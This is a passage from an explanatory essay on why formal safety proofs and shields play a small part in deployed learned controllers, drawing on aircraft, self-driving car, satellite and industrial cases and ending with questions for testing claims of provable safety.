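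However, regulators use averages too. The EU's suggested threshold for driverless vehicles is a number of deaths per hour, and crash statistics are averages. A limit on an average can be acceptable if it is low enough, but the developer then has to show that the real system meets it, which again means driving tens of millions of hours. Shields and barrier conditions don't rely on averages, so this weakness can't explain why they are also rare.

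### Software that keeps changing

A proof about one version of a network doesn't cover the next version. The X-62A team kept changing its software during the test flights, and Waymo keeps updating the software in its fleet.

Current tools verify networks much faster than Reluplex did, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. The tools still cannot handle large networks, and someone still has to decide whether the old property is right for the new version.

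Frequent updates are a good reason to prove properties of the parts around the network, since a proof about an unchanged filter can still hold after a new release. Zheng and colleagues hope to extend this to other components, so that an update that respects a component's agreed inputs and outputs would need only a local check.

### Assessors who accept other evidence

A company has little reason to pay for a proof that no assessor requires. The rules for cars require hazard analyses, tests and monitoring, and the X-62A flew without a published proof for its agents. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had been off limits because of its high risk and "lack of independent control". Safety pilots provided that control on the X-62A.

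The cause could also run the other way, with assessors not asking for proofs because few applicants could supply one. EASA already wants evidence that a network behaves stably across all its operating conditions, and Christensen and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can provide this for a large range of inputs. They see this as a reason to combine the network with a lookup table. A regulator might well give credit for a sound proof, as DO-333 already allows for ordinary software.

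### Barriers that already exist

One possible reason formal guarantees play a small part is that other safeguards are cheaper or already in place. A fence costs much less than a proof about a walking robot, and it still works when the software changes. Chemical plants had relief valves and shutdown systems long before anyone installed a learned controller. This is the most convincing explanation for the industrial systems in the table, because most of the others don't apply to them very well.

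A car in traffic can't be kept safe by fencing it in. A proof would be most valuable there, but that is also where hazards are hardest to define and perception matters most. Where a proof would be fairly easy, a barrier has often made it unnecessary. Together, these facts explain more about why formal guarantees play a small part than any one of the eight reasons alone.

### Shields and industrial overrides

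The comparison so far may understate the role of formal safe RL, because a shield does much the same job as the local checks in a data centre or a Simplex monitor. Wan and colleagues show mathematically that shields, barrier filters and Simplex are special cases of the same arrangement. On this view, industry has used the central idea of formal safe RL for decades.

The difference may lie in what somebody has established about the backup on the real plant. The guarantee by Wan and colleagues includes η, the risk that remains in the backup's design, but they leave its calculation to others. Showing that a backup is safe can be easy in simulation. One of the filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) lets a simulated car carry out a command only if the car can still stop afterwards. The filter is provably valid because standing still is always safe in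 that benchmark, though on a real street a stationary car can block a fire engine.

InnoCube has a backup with a similar role. A monitor called the Safety Cage switches off the learned controller if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second or breaks another limit. The satellite then tumbles freely, which is safe because it has solar panels on each long side and gains more power than it uses while tumbling. The engineers established this by analysing the satellite's energy budget, without using any theorem about reinforcement learning.

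The limits on InnoCube's wheels even allow a short proof. A satellite can take up only as much rotation as its wheels give it, so if everything starts at rest, its turning rate is

ω = (wheel inertia × wheel speed) / satellite inertia

At the wheel's limit of 1,500 rpm, or 157 radians per second, Djebko and colleagues' figures give

ω = (0.0000568 × 157) / 0.0428 ≈ 0.21 radians per second

or about 12 degrees per second, whatever the network commands. The satellite turns more easily about its long axis, where a lower wheel limit of 700 rpm still permits about 24 degrees per second. On that axis, the monitor has to enforce the limit of 20.

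Engineers make many such calculations without calling them formal methods, for instance when sizing a relief valve. If these count as formal guarantees, they play a large part in the table. But no machine-checked proof or safe RL algorithm in the table supports the main claim about a system in use.

### Proofs about the surrounding parts

Formal methods have also produced results about real systems. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites several. In one, Jeannin and colleagues worked out the regions in which ACAS X's advice is safe, given stated assumptions about how the aircraft move, and verified them with a theorem prover. They then compared these regions with a version of the system and found cases in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. This evidence is useful, but it concerns an optimised table rather than a learned network.

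ModelPlex turns a verified model into a monitor that checks during operation whether the real machine still behaves as the model allows. The monitor can't correct a wrong model, but it can trigger a backup when the proof no longer applies.

The guardrails that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A are the strongest example in the air. At each moment, a computer simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds. Let φ(θ) be the aircraft's simulated state after θ seconds, h its margin to the safety limits, and h_b its margin inside a smaller set of states, such as level flight, that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The current state is recoverable if

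min{ h_b(φ(T)), min h(φ(θ)) } ≥ 0

where the inner minimum covers every θ from 0 to T. If the lowest permitted altitude is 5,000 ft and the simulated recovery never goes below 5,300 ft before the aircraft levels out, the aircraft has 300 ft to spare. A theorem then guarantees that the backup can keep the aircraft safe from any such state. It assumes that the simulated manoeuvre is accurate, and the real actuators' behaviour was enough to push the aircraft slightly past its g limits.

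### The nearest cases in 2025 and 2026

No public account seems to describe a system in service in 2025 or 2026 whose safety argument relies on formal safe RL. The guardrails on the X-62A come close, but they supervised a human pilot. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that when learned agents fly the aircraft, test pilots are still there to disconnect them.

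The other close cases are in space. In May 2025, a policy trained by RL steered Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, and a pre-programmed rule switched back to the ordinary controller (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). On 30 October 2025, a network brought the InnoCube satellite to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds. It operated under rule-based limits, and later experiments had a maximum duration of 15 minutes.

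The satellite that Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tested had to point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached that direction, the network turned the sensor away, as intended. They also describe safety guardrails that can use barrier conditions, but they have left the results for a later paper, so their published case for safety currently depends on staged testing.

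*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) reports that a barrier filter removed every violation of a forbidden pointing zone in simulation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a filter with a safety certificate, but leaves uncertainty about the plant and use on real machines to future work. These methods could be used in orbit fairly soon, since both the satellites and the forbidden zones are simple to describe.

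### Two biases in the evidence

Companies publish little about their safeguards, so systems marked "none public" in the table may still have formal proofs. Waymo could have proved properties of its validation layer, and Yokkaichi's owner could have verified an interlock, without telling anyone. But a proof would make good publicity, and these companies have publicised their test results. Their silence is therefore some evidence that the main safety claim doesn't depend on a proof, but much weaker evidence that they haven't proved smaller properties of individual parts.

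The choice of systems probably introduces a larger bias. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues think that early experiments with learned spacecraft control have focused on pointing because it is easier to train and safer to test than moving the craft through space. InnoCube can tumble without harm, TCV's vessel can survive a disruption, and a server that gets too hot can slow itself down. If engineers proposed 100 uses for learned controllers and only the 20 that tolerate errors went ahead, all 20 might work well without a proof. That would not show whether the other 80 need one.

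Projects that stop early are harder to find. Djebko and colleagues mention HOPAS, an earlier attempt to let a learned controller adjust the pointing commands of a European satellite. Its full closed-loop control never got beyond simulation and ground tests. A survey of such projects could show whether the lack of a guarantee held them back. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which people don't trust a system enough to test it and can't test it enough to trust it. A proof might help with the first flight, even if later test results made the proof less important.

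### How to examine a claim of provable safety

Six questions are usually enough to find out what a new claim is worth:

1. What event does the proof exclude, and does it do so on average, at each step or for the whole run?
2. Does it cover the network, a filter around it or the whole closed loop?
3. What does it assume about the machine and its sensors, and who has measured this on the real machine?
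4. Can a command reach the machinery without passing the check? Wan and colleagues warn that a rule which skips the check whenever the network reports high confidence creates such a route.
5. What does the backup do, and is the state it leads to safe in the place of use?
6. If somebody deleted the proof, which part of the claim would fail?

Suppose a company advertises a wheeled warehouse robot that is "provably unable to hit a person". The robot travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1.5 m to stop. The company has proved that a filter always brakes in time for a stationary person whom the sensors have detected. But it measured the braking on dry concrete, and on a wet floor with half the grip, the robot would need 2.5 m to stop.

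If the robot works behind a fence, the proof adds almost nothing to the safety of people outside the fence. If it works in an open aisle, the proof supports the claim about braking on a dry floor, but the company still needs evidence that the sensors detect people, the floor stays dry, and the robot can cope with somebody who walks towards it.
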